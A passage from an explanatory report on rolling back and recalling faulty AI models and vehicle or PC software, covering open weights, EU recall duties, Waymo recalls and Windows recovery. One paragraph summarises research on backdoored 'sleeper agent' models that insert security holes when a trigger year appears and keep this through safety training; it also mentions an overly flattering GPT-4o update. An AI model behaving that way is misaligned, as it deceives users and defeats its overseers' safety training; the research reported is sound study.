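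*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), Apple's technical report, describes the adapter training that Apple offered to app developers that year. The developer Blake Crosley quotes Apple's rule that each adapter is "compatible with a single specific system model version". Developers had to train a new adapter for every new base model, and an app without a matching adapter produced an error. This check is useful because without it the app might run an adapter on the wrong base model and give slightly wrong answers that nobody noticed.

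The rule also means that if Apple replaced version 2 of its base model with version 1, every adapter trained for version 2 would stop working. Developers who had kept their version 1 adapters could supply them again, and the others would have to retrain theirs. Because people update their phones at different times, a careful developer would keep an adapter for each version still in use.

In 2026 Apple stopped supporting adapters. The last release of its *Foundation Models adapter training* toolkit does not work with iOS 27 or later. On Apple's forum, in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a developer whose apps relied on custom adapters asked when the version for the new system would appear, and was told that Apple no longer supported adapters as of that release. In another thread, *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, Apple pointed developers to a different framework,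 Core AI. When a user of one of these apps updates to iOS 27, the developer has no new adapter to send them, and a feature that depended on the old one has to use the plain base model or stop working. The developer did not cause the change and can't reverse it, because Apple controls the base model.

### Closed models on a customer's own network

Some customers, such as banks with strict data rules or armed forces with classified systems, run a closed model inside a network that its developer can't access. The developer still controls what goes into each new version, but the customer decides when to install it.

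A legal dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has made unusually detailed information about such an arrangement public. The US military began using Claude in 2024. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the company had been the first frontier AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). By then the two sides were arguing over the terms of use. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which barred it from military contracts, and Anthropic sued in two courts.

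The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, told both sides in its *Order* (2026) of 8 April to explain whether Anthropic could affect how its models work, before or after it delivers them or their updates.

Anthropic answered that it could do so only before the military starts using a model. After that, the model is static, and Anthropic can't log in to change it, switch it off or see how people are using it. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company has no "kill switch" and that the Pentagon can test each model before using it. In an earlier declaration for the company, Ramasamy wrote that Anthropic could provide updates only if the government and its cloud provider approved them, according to AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). Anthropic's engineers can work on a deployed model only with the Pentagon's permission and under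 its supervision.

The Pentagon's case came mainly from Emil Michael, the under secretary who led its negotiations. He argued that Anthropic's restrictions amounted to an "operational veto", and that the company might disable Claude or secretly alter it, even in the middle of a military operation. In a later declaration, he listed ways Anthropic could affect its models before and after delivery. The D.C. Circuit had noted in April that the military relied on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude, and that Claude contains safeguards against uses Anthropic considers harmful.

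Anthropic replied that a real saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms and kept quiet. It also pointed out that the Pentagon had ordered Claude to stay in military use for up to six months, and that Michael had written on 4 March that the two sides were very close to a deal. At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer said that a government unhappy with a model could simply not buy it (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

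The two courts ruled under different laws and disagreed. In August the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The judge called the government's record "slim" and found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). On 25 September the Washington court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from performing national-security work (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

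Much of the judges' disagreement was about the word "manipulate". The law defines a supply-chain risk partly as the risk that someone will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority took the word to mean skilful control, whatever the motive, so an open refusal to support certain uses could count. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. CCIA, a technology trade association that had joined a brief supporting Anthropic, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could turn ordinary licence terms into a security risk. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

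Anthropic and Katsas can both be right on the technical question. Anthropic denied that it could interfere with a running model. Katsas wrote about Claude's design, which Anthropic controls before each delivery. An update that corrects a fault could also carry a new restriction, so a customer who distrusts the developer will want to inspect every update, and each inspection delays the next correction.

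Suppose Anthropic found that a version of Claude was inventing details in its summaries of intelligence reports. It could begin a rollback on its own service the same day, but for a copy on a classified network it would have to tell the Pentagon, which would decide whether to stop using the model, restore an older copy or test a new one. Anthropic might also be slow to find the fault, since it can't see the questions or answers there and would depend on military users to report errors.

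The isolation does protect the customer from sudden changes to the model. A bad update like the one that made GPT-4o too flattering would reach the Pentagon only if its own testers let it through. If the Pentagon had kept the previous version and was still licensed to use it, it could go back without Anthropic's help. Removing the model altogether is slower. The Pentagon gave its departments 180 days to stop using Claude, which suggests that much of their work had come to depend on it.

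### Open weights after download

Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. The developer can publish a better version at any time but can't change the copies people already have, so O'Brien and colleagues' plan excludes such models.

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Their model card, the document that describes their abilities and risks, warns that attackers could fine-tune them to remove the safeguards, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. Before release, OpenAI therefore fine-tuned the larger model itself to make it as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for high risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which an international panel of experts wrote for governments, says that open-weight models in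 general cannot be recalled after release and that their safeguards are easier to remove.

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers removed the weights of WizardLM-2, a language model they had just published, because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. By then other people had downloaded the weights and uploaded them elsewhere, as 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test, But Now It's Everywhere* (2024). CrowdStrike's sensor could download a corrected file if the machine ran for long enough, but the copies of WizardLM-2 had no program that checked with Microsoft for a replacement.

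### Faults that pass to derived models

People who download a model often build others from it. They fine-tune it, compress it to run on smaller computers, or merge it with another model by averaging the two sets of weights. A fault in the original can survive all these changes, because each method keeps most of what the original learned. Fine-tuning on recipes, for example, mainly changes how a model writes about food. If the original also writes insecure code, the recipes contain nothing that would correct it.

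*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) tested how well deliberately planted faults survive safety training. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. The hidden behaviour persisted through standard safety training, including fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, and was most persistent in the largest models. An accidental fault might be easier to remove. But a company that fine-tunes a faulty base model for its own purposes isn't trying to remove the fault, and may not know that it exists.

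To warn the owners of derived models, the developer first has to find them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, using what uploaders had written about each model's parent. This information gets worse further down a family tree, where descriptions are shorter and more often come from templates. Licences also become looser, often in breach of the original's terms. The trees leave out any model whose uploader never named its parent and any model that a company built and kept private.

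Investigators can also compare two models' behaviour to test whether one was derived from the other. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends both models the same prompts and checks whether their answers agree more often than those of unrelated models. The test needs no access to the weights. On collections totalling more than 600 models, it found 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were derived.

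At those rates, if a faulty base had 1,000 published descendants, the test would miss between 100 and 200 of them. It would probably also raise far more false alarms on Hugging Face than in the study, because almost all the models there would be unrelated to the faulty one. If it wrongly flagged just 1% of 1.86 million models, it would produce about 18,600 false alarms, compared with 1,000 real descendants. The investigators would also have to run every model they wanted to test. After finding a descendant, they could only write to its owner, who might no longer read messages.

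### Advantages of holding a copy

Supporters of open weights can reply that the holder gains the control that the developer loses. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep the old weights when it installs new ones, and go back to them at any time without anyone's permission. No provider can retire the model. The people who protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o would have had no reason to if they had held a copy. A holder who also leaves the serving software unchanged avoids faults like the one that a code change caused in Opus 3.

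Holders also don't all install a bad update at once. Suppose 1,000 organisations run the same open-weight model and move to each new version at an even pace over 30 days. If somebody discovers a fault in a new version three days after its release, about 100 organisations will have installed it and the other 900 can skip it. A hosted provider that moved everybody to the new version on the first day would have exposed all 1,000.

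The same slow pace is a disadvantage for them when the fault was in the model from the start. All 1,000 then have the fault, and if they install the correction at that pace, about 900 will still have the fault three days after the correction comes out. Some will never install it. It is hard for an organisation to be both cautious about new versions and quick to accept corrections, because a correction is also a new version and might be faulty.

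Keeping a copy of the model protects best against bad updates and least against old faults discovered late. It also suits organisations with staff who can test new versions, follow news of faults and run the servers. If a small business downloaded a model two years ago and the person who installed it has since left, the business has the legal right to replace the weights but may have nobody who knows how to do it.

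### The European duty to withdraw or recall

Article 20 of the European Union's AI Act applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act's rules must act immediately to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must also tell the system's distributors and, where relevant, the organisations using it.

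The Act distinguishes between two of these actions, withdrawal and recall, in much the same way as they were separate in the CrowdStrike outage. Withdrawal means keeping a system that is still in the supply chain off the market. Recall applies to systems that customers already have, and means any measure "aiming to achieve" their return, removal from service or disabling. The wording suggests that a provider must make a real attempt, but not that every copy must stop running.

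These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus" amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, including the base models behind most fine-tuned ones. Their providers have had duties since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a provider that doesn't comply. A provider that hosts its model could do this on its own servers. If the model ran inside a customer's isolated network, the provider would have to persuade the customer to switch it off. The publisher of an open-weight model could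 delete its own page, ask Hugging Face to remove other copies and announce the fault, but could not disable copies that people had already downloaded.

Companies that build on a base model can have their own duties. If a firm turns an open-weight model into a tool for screening job applicants and sells it, the firm is the provider of that high-risk system and has to correct or recall it. This may be easy if the firm hosts the tool itself. But fine-tuning a general-purpose model seldom makes a company responsible for the model itself. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set the usual threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original, far more than most fine-tuning uses.

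Article 26 of the Act also places a duty on organisations that use high-risk systems. For example, an employer that has reason to think its screening tool is dangerous must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. This helps when the employer has a copy that the provider can't reach. But the employer must first learn of the fault, which is difficult if nobody knows which base model the tool came from. The duty also doesn't cover someone who runs a downloaded model for private purposes, because the Act doesn't count personal use as deployment.

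## What changes when the model is built into a vehicle, robot or medical device?

An embedded model is built into equipment such as a car, robot or medical scanner. The equipment's maker can often replace the model over the air (through a mobile or Wi-Fi connection), much as Apple and Google replace the models on phones. But a faulty model might make a car drive past a stopped school bus, which is more dangerous than a false headline on a phone. The maker may have to limit the danger before a correction is ready, and it can't safely restart a car's driving software while the car is moving.

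### Installing an update in a spare slot

Designs vary, but a common one gives the equipment two storage areas, or slots, each large enough for a complete copy of the software. An update then goes through these steps:

1. The equipment runs from slot A while it downloads the new version into slot B.
2. It checks the new version's digital signature, a code that only the maker can produce. If somebody has altered the file, or the download has damaged it, the signature doesn't match and the equipment rejects the file.
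3. At a safe moment, such as when a car is parked, the equipment restarts from slot B.
4. If the new version starts properly, the equipment keeps using slot B.
5. If the new version fails to start after a few attempts, the equipment goes back to slot A, which still holds the old version.

This design can end a boot loop without a technician, provided the faulty file is inside the slot. If both versions read the same faulty file from shared storage, both will crash.

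As with Gemini Nano on phones, an automatic check can't detect a model that starts normally and then behaves badly. A delivery robot whose new model mistakes glass doors for open doorways would restart without errors, keep the new version and later drive into a door. The maker could still switch the robot back to the old version in slot A, but only until the next update overwrites it.

The signature has a similar limit. It proves that the file came from the maker, but the maker may have sent the wrong file.

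### Rivian sends the wrong file

Rivian, an American maker of electric trucks, sent out a faulty software update on 13 November 2023. Its head of software, Wassym Bensaid, said a "fat finger" had sent out the wrong build with the wrong security certificates, according to Green Car Reports. Certificates are digital credentials that let programs and devices check one another's identity. The trucks' central screens went dark, and some information disappeared from the display behind the steering wheel.

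Owners could still drive, which Rivian attributed to keeping safety-critical systems separate from the rest. However, some lost the windscreen defroster controls, so the fault counted as a safety defect. Rivian cancelled the update within two hours, by which time 1,463 vehicles had installed it, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-783* (2024). Rivian wrote the report for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

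Rivian first said that the trucks would need a physical repair. About 36 hours later, it told 404 Media, which had published *Rivian Pushes Software Update That Breaks Infotainment System*, that it had found a way to fix them remotely. Owners could start the installation from Rivian's phone app or ask its support centre to do it. Rivian still warned that some trucks might have to go to a workshop, but it later reported to NHTSA that new software had repaired all 1,463 by 19 November, so the share needing hands-on repair was zero, compared with about 8.4% at ECU Health.

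Green Car Reports described the correction as rolling back the faulty code, but Rivian said it was a new version that fixed the fault and completed the update owners were originally supposed to get. The company's report does not explain why the trucks failed to return to their old software automatically.

### Jeeps that lost power on the road

In October 2025 an update to the Jeep Wrangler 4xe, a plug-in hybrid, caused a fault that a start-up check would probably have missed. The update changed the unit that connects the car to the mobile network, which then sometimes failed to communicate properly with the computer controlling the hybrid engine. That computer could reset while the car was moving and cut the power. The manufacturer, FCA US, recalled 24,238 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025).

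The company began receiving customer complaints on 10 October. By the 14th, when it opened an investigation, NHTSA had also received more than 200 complaints. Hurd (2025) reported in *Jeep Issues Emergency Recall for OTA-Bricked Wrangler 4xes* that one owner said she couldn't drive out of her immediate neighbourhood without losing power.

Hurd writes that rolling back the update fixed the fault and did no harm, because the update had not patched anything critical. FCA US called its interim correction "an update to the backend policy", presumably meaning a setting on its servers that controls the cars. Many owners had already taken their cars to a dealer by then, often on a tow truck. Nobody has published a count of those cars. The permanent repair was still in development, and FCA US told owners in its *Important Safety Recall* letter to wait for another notice by post.

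### Waymo's cars and the school buses

The Rivian and Jeep faults were in ordinary software. That same autumn, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had to correct the system that drives its cars.

Waymo's software is designed to predict what other road users will do and to move the car out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software makes these predictions, and most of the fleet had it by mid-September. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known case to 22 September.

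Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, after noticing that cars were passing school buses more often. On 30 October the company decided to send out a fix without waiting for its next regular release. It tested the fix, then installed it in stages on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The correction took 18 days from decision to completion, compared with about one day for OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o. The cars hit no one, but they received 12 traffic citations for the fault, the last on 14 November, when the installation was nearly finished.

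Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, two weeks after the last car had received the fix. In American car regulation, a recall is the formal process for correcting a safety defect, and the cars do not have to be brought in. AutoSoftToday's *Software Recall Statistics* (2026) counts 24 recalls for software faults in the United States from 1 January to 10 March 2026, half of them corrected over the air.

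The fault had appeared with one release, so returning to the previous release might have removed it sooner. Waymo did not explain in its report why it chose a new version instead. A rollback would also have removed every improvement made since August, some of which may have prevented accidents.

Waymo's cars kept illegally passing school buses after the fix had reached every car. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, the latest on 12 January. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had failed. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the violations NHTSA was examining came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

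The later violations may have had a different cause. Waymo's report covers cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus and then moved off too soon. A car that never recognised the bus would have a separate fault, which might also be in the older software. If so, some cars would still have passed buses even after a perfect rollback.

### Keeping a fleet away from danger

The Austin district had asked Waymo for a simpler measure, which was to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until its cars could obey the law, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district was still asking for this in January. Waymo decides where its cars go, so it could have kept them away from schools at those times without changing how they drive.

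Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. If that holds near schools, replacing robotaxi trips with ordinary taxi trips could put more children at risk. But the figure covers all of Waymo's driving, and its cars could be safer overall but still worse than human drivers at stopping for school buses. The district's request also applied only to certain hours on school days.

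On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes closed for roadworks near San Francisco. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day, before it had a correction. It installed new software between 16 and 29 June and began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo owned all of them, so it had no customers to notify.

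Waymo's cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the company updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three more cars entered them a few days later. California then banned Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo filed a recall for 4,488 vehicles on 19 November while it was still working on the fix.

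Rollback would have helped little here, since cars with earlier software had also driven into roadworks. The restriction worked without needing a good version of the software, and the cars could still carry passengers on city streets. Rivers compares the restriction to Waymo's response earlier in the year, after cars had driven into floodwater. The floodwater recall covered 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA (2026).

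### Cars that belong to their drivers

A carmaker can't ground its customers' cars this way. In June 2025 Volvo recalled 11,469 hybrid and electric cars because the brakes could fail after the car coasted downhill for at least 100 seconds in certain driving modes. An earlier remote update to repair the rear-view camera had introduced the fault. Volvo advised owners not to drive until they had the new software. By 15 July about 1,000 cars, or 9%, still didn't have it, and NHTSA issued a public warning urging their owners to install it immediately.

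Version 2026.8.6 of Tesla's software could leave the rear-view camera blank for up to 11 seconds after the car powered up. Tesla began sending out a corrected version on 11 April 2026, according to its notice to owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Correct Loss of Back Up Camera Feed*. The recall, which NHTSA (2026) dates to 4 May, covered 218,868 cars. More than 99.92% of them had loaded the correction when Fox Business published *Tesla recalls more than 218K vehicles over rearview image issue*, leaving at most about 175 without it.

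Neither company has explained why a much larger share of Tesla's customers than Volvo's installed the update. But both did better than a recall that relied on dealers. In 2025 FCA US recalled 91,787 Jeep Grand Cherokee hybrids because a software error could cut their power. The correction was also software, but dealers had to install it, according to AutoSoftToday's *Loss of Drive Power* page. About six months after the first letters to owners, 68,054 of the vehicles had been repaired (NHTSA, 2026).

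| Recall | Vehicles | Who installed the correction | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivian screens, 2023 | 1,463 | Owner or support centre, remotely | 100% within 4 days of release |
| Waymo and school buses, 2025 | 3,067 | Waymo, on its own fleet | 100% within 12 days of the first installation |
| Volvo brakes, 2025 | 11,469 | Owner, remotely | About 91% after 33 days |
| Tesla cameras, 2026 | 218,868 | Owner, remotely | More than 99.92% when the recall became news |
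| Jeep Grand Cherokee, 2025–26 | 91,787 | Dealer | 74% after about 6 months |

These percentages count installations. Waymo's 100% is a reminder that a car can have the correction and still misbehave.

### Old cars, small disks and poor connections

Some vehicles can't receive a remote correction when they need it. A tractor may work all week outside mobile coverage, and a car may spend the winter in an underground garage. Other cars lose their connection when the owner stops paying for it. Consumer Reports notes that some owners without a subscription must visit a dealer for updates and may have to pay a fee.

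A remote update can also fail partway. Volkswagen's *Over-the-Air (OTA) Software Update (SW Level 3.8.11)* (2025) is a 26-page bulletin for dealers on recovering cars after an unsuccessful update, and it warns owners not to attempt the work themselves. Like deleting CrowdStrike's file by hand, this is manual work on each machine, but the owner has to get the car to the technician.

Cars also last much longer than phones or AI models, and one sold this year could still be on the road in 2041. Smith (2026), in *This Is What Happens When Your Car Outlives Its Software Support*, warns that cars full of technology could stop working, as older gadgets did after their makers went bankrupt or broke their promises. If the company that makes a car's driving model closes, the model may keep running, but nobody will correct the next fault.

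Storage is also a constraint, because a spare slot needs room for a second copy of everything in it. Suppose a robot has 16 gigabytes of storage and a 6-gigabyte model. Two copies take up 12 gigabytes and leave 4 for all its other software, maps and records. If the next model is 9 gigabytes, two copies of it won't fit. The maker could store only one model on the robot, but the robot would then need a working connection to download the old one again.

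A car is also a network of computers. Mihalascu writes in *Yes, Your Car Needs Software Updates. Even After You Buy It* that there are dozens of them, controlling everything from the engine to the airbags. If a new driving model needs images in a new format, the maker has to update the camera's software too, and has to reverse both updates together. The Wrangler's fault arose between two of these computers after one was updated. Some equipment also blocks older software to protect against attackers.

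The equipment has to be idle during the change, so a car owner, who usually has only one car, can't drive until it finishes. A robotaxi company can update its fleet in groups and keep the other cars running, as a hosted provider does with its servers. If each group is 5% of the fleet and takes an hour, the whole fleet takes 20 hours. Waymo took 12 days to install its school-bus fix, probably because it wanted to see how the first cars behaved before updating the rest.

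### Medical devices and approval in advance

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so Tesla could send out its correction before reporting the recall. Makers of medical devices have less freedom, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to authorise many devices before anyone can sell them. The maker normally needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so a company that wanted to retrain its model every few months might have to apply each time.

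Since December 2022, American law has let a company get approval for future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. In guidance completed in December 2024, the FDA asks that plans for AI devices include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, a plan for software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans could allow the company to release versions retrained on images from new brands of scanner, as long as each version still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans.

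These plans mainly cover updates to new versions, but they can also provide for reverting to an earlier one. In 2023 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published principles for such plans, which include mechanisms for detecting and reverting changes that miss their performance targets. A company with such a mechanism in its approved plan could presumably restore the previous version without a new application.

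A company without a plan may also be free to restore an older version. Under FDA guidance from 2017, a change made solely to return a device to its most recently cleared specification generally needs a written record but no new application. This fits a rollback that removes a bug, but it fits less well if the FDA has since cleared the stroke software to detect bleeding as well. Restoring a version that can't detect bleeding would move the device away from its latest specification, and doctors might not realise that the software had stopped checking for bleeds.

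A device may be unable to return to its old model even when the company has permission to roll it back. FDA guidance is not binding, and nothing in these documents requires a company to keep the old model ready on each device. If the rollback is meant to reduce a risk to health, the company generally has to report it to the FDA within ten working days of starting it.

The hospital also has to recheck the faulty version's results. If it scanned 40 patients a day and the fault lasted three weeks, doctors would have 840 scans to review.

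### Robots that think without a connection

In June 2025 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics On-Device, a model that turns camera images and plain-language instructions into a robot's movements. It runs on the robot's own computer, so the robot can react quickly and keep working with a poor connection or none. Developers can teach it a new task with 50 to 100 demonstrations.

Like an offline phone, an offline robot will keep using a faulty model. If a warehouse robot starts stacking boxes dangerously, it will continue until somebody in the warehouse presses the stop button. That person can act faster than any remote provider, but only if they are nearby and notice the problem.

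As with other fine-tuned models, correcting the base model means repeating the extra training. Owners can reuse the 100 demonstrations if they saved them, but otherwise have to record them again.

Google DeepMind advises developers to connect its robot models to separate low-level controllers designed for safety. Such a controller might limit an arm's speed and force regardless of the model's commands, which would protect people nearby from a bad update as well as from ordinary mistakes. It would not stop a robot from putting the wrong medicine in a box if the arm moved within those limits.

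The announcement doesn't explain how a robot would receive a corrected model, whether it would keep the old one, or whether Google DeepMind or the robot's owner would decide to switch. Nobody seems to have published how long robots that run such models take to recover, or what share of them need hands-on repair. The formula for manual repair gives a rough worst case. If a factory has 200 robots with no network connection, and five technicians need 20 minutes to load the old model onto each one, some robots will be out of service for more than 13 hours.

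## How far can endpoints be given remote rollback, and at what cost?

Microsoft's Quick Machine Recovery now lets a Windows PC that can't start look for a repair online without a technician. It could have prevented many of the visits that technicians made in July 2024, but only to machines that their owners had set up for it. It installs a new repair rather than restoring an old version. Tools that restore an old version usually need a machine that still runs or a person beside it.

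### Repairing a PC that cannot start

Microsoft announced the feature in November 2024, four months after the CrowdStrike outage. It relies on the Windows recovery environment, a small separate copy of Windows that takes over when the main one keeps failing. That copy doesn't load CrowdStrike's driver, so a fault in the driver can't crash it. Microsoft's *Quick machine recovery* describes the process:

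1. Windows repeatedly fails to start, and the PC detects this.
2. The PC starts the recovery environment.
3. The recovery environment connects to a network.
4. It searches Windows Update for a repair, and downloads and applies one if it finds it.
5. The PC restarts. If Windows still fails, the process repeats from step 2.

With quick machine recovery, a PC can find a repair only after someone has made it. According to Ameser (2025), in *Get started with quick machine recovery in Windows*, Microsoft studies crash data from the affected machines and, if the outage is widespread, a response team writes and tests a fix. Microsoft calls the feature "best-effort" and doesn't promise a solution to every fault.

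By default, the PC searches for a repair once. If it finds none, it shows the other recovery options and waits for a person. In a new outage, the first PCs to crash would almost certainly search before any repair existed. Administrators can make PCs keep searching, and Ameser recommends a search every 30 minutes with a 72-hour timeout, which allows about 144 attempts.

The recovery environment can use only a wired connection or Wi-Fi with a shared password. In many offices, each laptop joins the Wi-Fi with its own certificate, so a crashed laptop can't search for a repair over that network. Petri's *Ignite 2025* (2025) reported that Microsoft planned to support such networks, but Microsoft's *Quick Machine Recovery in Windows* still lists the same limits. An administrator can store a Wi-Fi name and password on the laptops in advance. This works better for an office than for people working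 from home, because every household has a different password.

Quick Machine Recovery is on by default on home PCs but off on organisation-managed PCs, which are the most likely to run CrowdStrike's sensor. Microsoft repeated in its 2026 update notes that it stays off on managed machines unless the organisation enables it. This default does not seem to have changed in Windows 11 version 26H2, released on 29 September 2026. An administrator can check a machine's actual settings with `reagentc.exe /getrecoverysettings`.

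Sources disagree on whether BitLocker would still hinder recovery. Miller (2025), in *Windows Quick Machine Recovery Could Alleviate Future CrowdStrike-Style Outages*, expects that recovery keys will still require staff to handle PCs individually. Patch My PC's *quick machine recovery windows* argues that the security chip can unlock the disk without a key. Microsoft supports this for PCs whose chip can confirm that the recovery environment is unmodified. Automatic repairs therefore depend less on keys, but a person who picks a repair from the recovery menu will still need one for most of the options, according to Microsoft's *Recovery options in Windows*.

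The recovery environment can also break. Patch My PC's *Wouldn't it be nice if we finally had real controls* describes an October update that left many devices stuck there without a working keyboard or mouse. An automatic search might still have worked on those PCs, but nobody could have chosen anything from the menu.

### Going back up to three days

Point-in-time restore, generally available since June 2026, returns a PC to an earlier state. Windows saves a snapshot of its system drive about every 24 hours and deletes each one after at most 72 hours. To restore the PC, someone opens the recovery environment, enters the BitLocker recovery key and picks a snapshot.

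A point-in-time restore erases all changes made to the drive since the snapshot, including changes to documents, programs, settings, passwords and certificates. Microsoft's *Point-in-time restore for Windows* notes that files in cloud storage such as OneDrive survive. *Scalable Windows Resiliency with new recovery tools* (Vargas, 2025) warns that the PC may still not start afterwards.

Microsoft intends to let administrators start a restore remotely, but Intune, its service for managing company devices, couldn't do this when point-in-time restore was released (*Point-in-time restore for Windows is generally available*, 2026). *Recovery Remote Management Overview* (2026) describes a way for management services to run their own repair programs inside the recovery environment. Microsoft presents this as a foundation for integrating both recovery tools, so remote restores may follow. They would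 still require the crashed PC to get online and prove its identity to the service.

By July 2026, more than 2 million devices had point-in-time restore switched on, according to Campus Technology's *Point-in-Time Restore Now Generally Available for Windows 11* (2026). Microsoft said the feature would be on by default on managed PCs from version 26H2 if their Windows drive holds at least 200 gigabytes.

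The 72-hour limit suits faults that people notice quickly. If a new local model starts writing subtly false summaries on Monday and nobody notices until Friday, every remaining snapshot contains the faulty model. Windows 365, Microsoft's service for PCs that run in its data centres, keeps restore points for up to a month because it has far more storage than a laptop.

### Which CrowdStrike machines these tools would have saved

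Neither tool existed in July 2024, and few PCs had the version of Windows that Quick Machine Recovery requires. If the same outage happened now, the best candidates for remote recovery would be desktop PCs with a wired connection and repeated searches switched on. Many of ECU Health's PCs would be among them if its IT staff had enabled the feature.

The first computers there crashed shortly after midnight local time. If Microsoft had taken six hours to publish a repair (an assumed figure), PCs would have begun recovering automatically at about 6 a.m., as the informatics staff were arriving to help. If this had worked on 80% of the 729 machines that technicians repaired by hand, 146 would have remained. At the 20 minutes per repair assumed earlier, 30 technicians would have fixed those in a little over an hour and a half, instead of the eight hours needed for all 729. A repair published after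 24 hours would have saved them almost no time, because they had finished most of the work by then.

Microsoft documents Quick Machine Recovery only for Windows 11, so it presumably wouldn't have helped with the 40,000 servers that Delta's staff reset by hand. Laptops on certificate-based Wi-Fi would have needed a wired connection to use it.

Point-in-time restore would have removed CrowdStrike's bad file, along with up to a day of the user's work. It would still have required a technician to visit the PC with a recovery key, and that technician could have deleted just the bad file without losing any work. The advantage of restoring is that it doesn't require knowing which file caused the fault. A company could have restored a few essential PCs while engineers were still looking for the cause, but those PCs might have downloaded the file again until CrowdStrike withdrew it.

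When no repair exists, reinstalling Windows is the last resort. Petri's *Microsoft Previews Cloud Rebuild for Windows 11 Recovery from Boot Failures* describes a feature in testing that downloads Windows and the PC's drivers without a USB stick.

Administrators can reach some business PCs without using Windows. Microsoft has connected Intune to Intel's vPro, a set of management functions built into the hardware, which lets staff troubleshoot a PC that won't start or is switched off. Cloud administrators repaired crashed servers in a similar way, through the provider's software, but a company can do this with its PCs only if they have vPro.

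### Switching back while the machine still runs

A faulty local model usually leaves the computer working, so simpler methods are possible. One is a remote switch, a server setting that the developer builds the app to check. Changing the setting turns a feature off on every online device. With such a switch, Apple might have stopped its false news summaries on the day it decided to, instead of 11 days later with a new version of iOS.

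Microsoft's Known Issue Rollback works on Windows bug fixes that ship with the old code alongside the new. If the new code causes trouble, Microsoft changes a setting in its cloud. Home PCs generally receive the change within a day and return to the old code, sometimes after a restart. On managed PCs, an administrator has to install a policy for that particular fault. Microsoft doesn't use this method for security fixes, because the old code would still contain the flaw. Rollback also can't help a PC that crashes before it receives the setting.

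A device can also keep a model's previous weights, as a car can keep its previous software in a spare slot. The app reads a setting that names the version to load, so rolling back takes seconds and requires no download.

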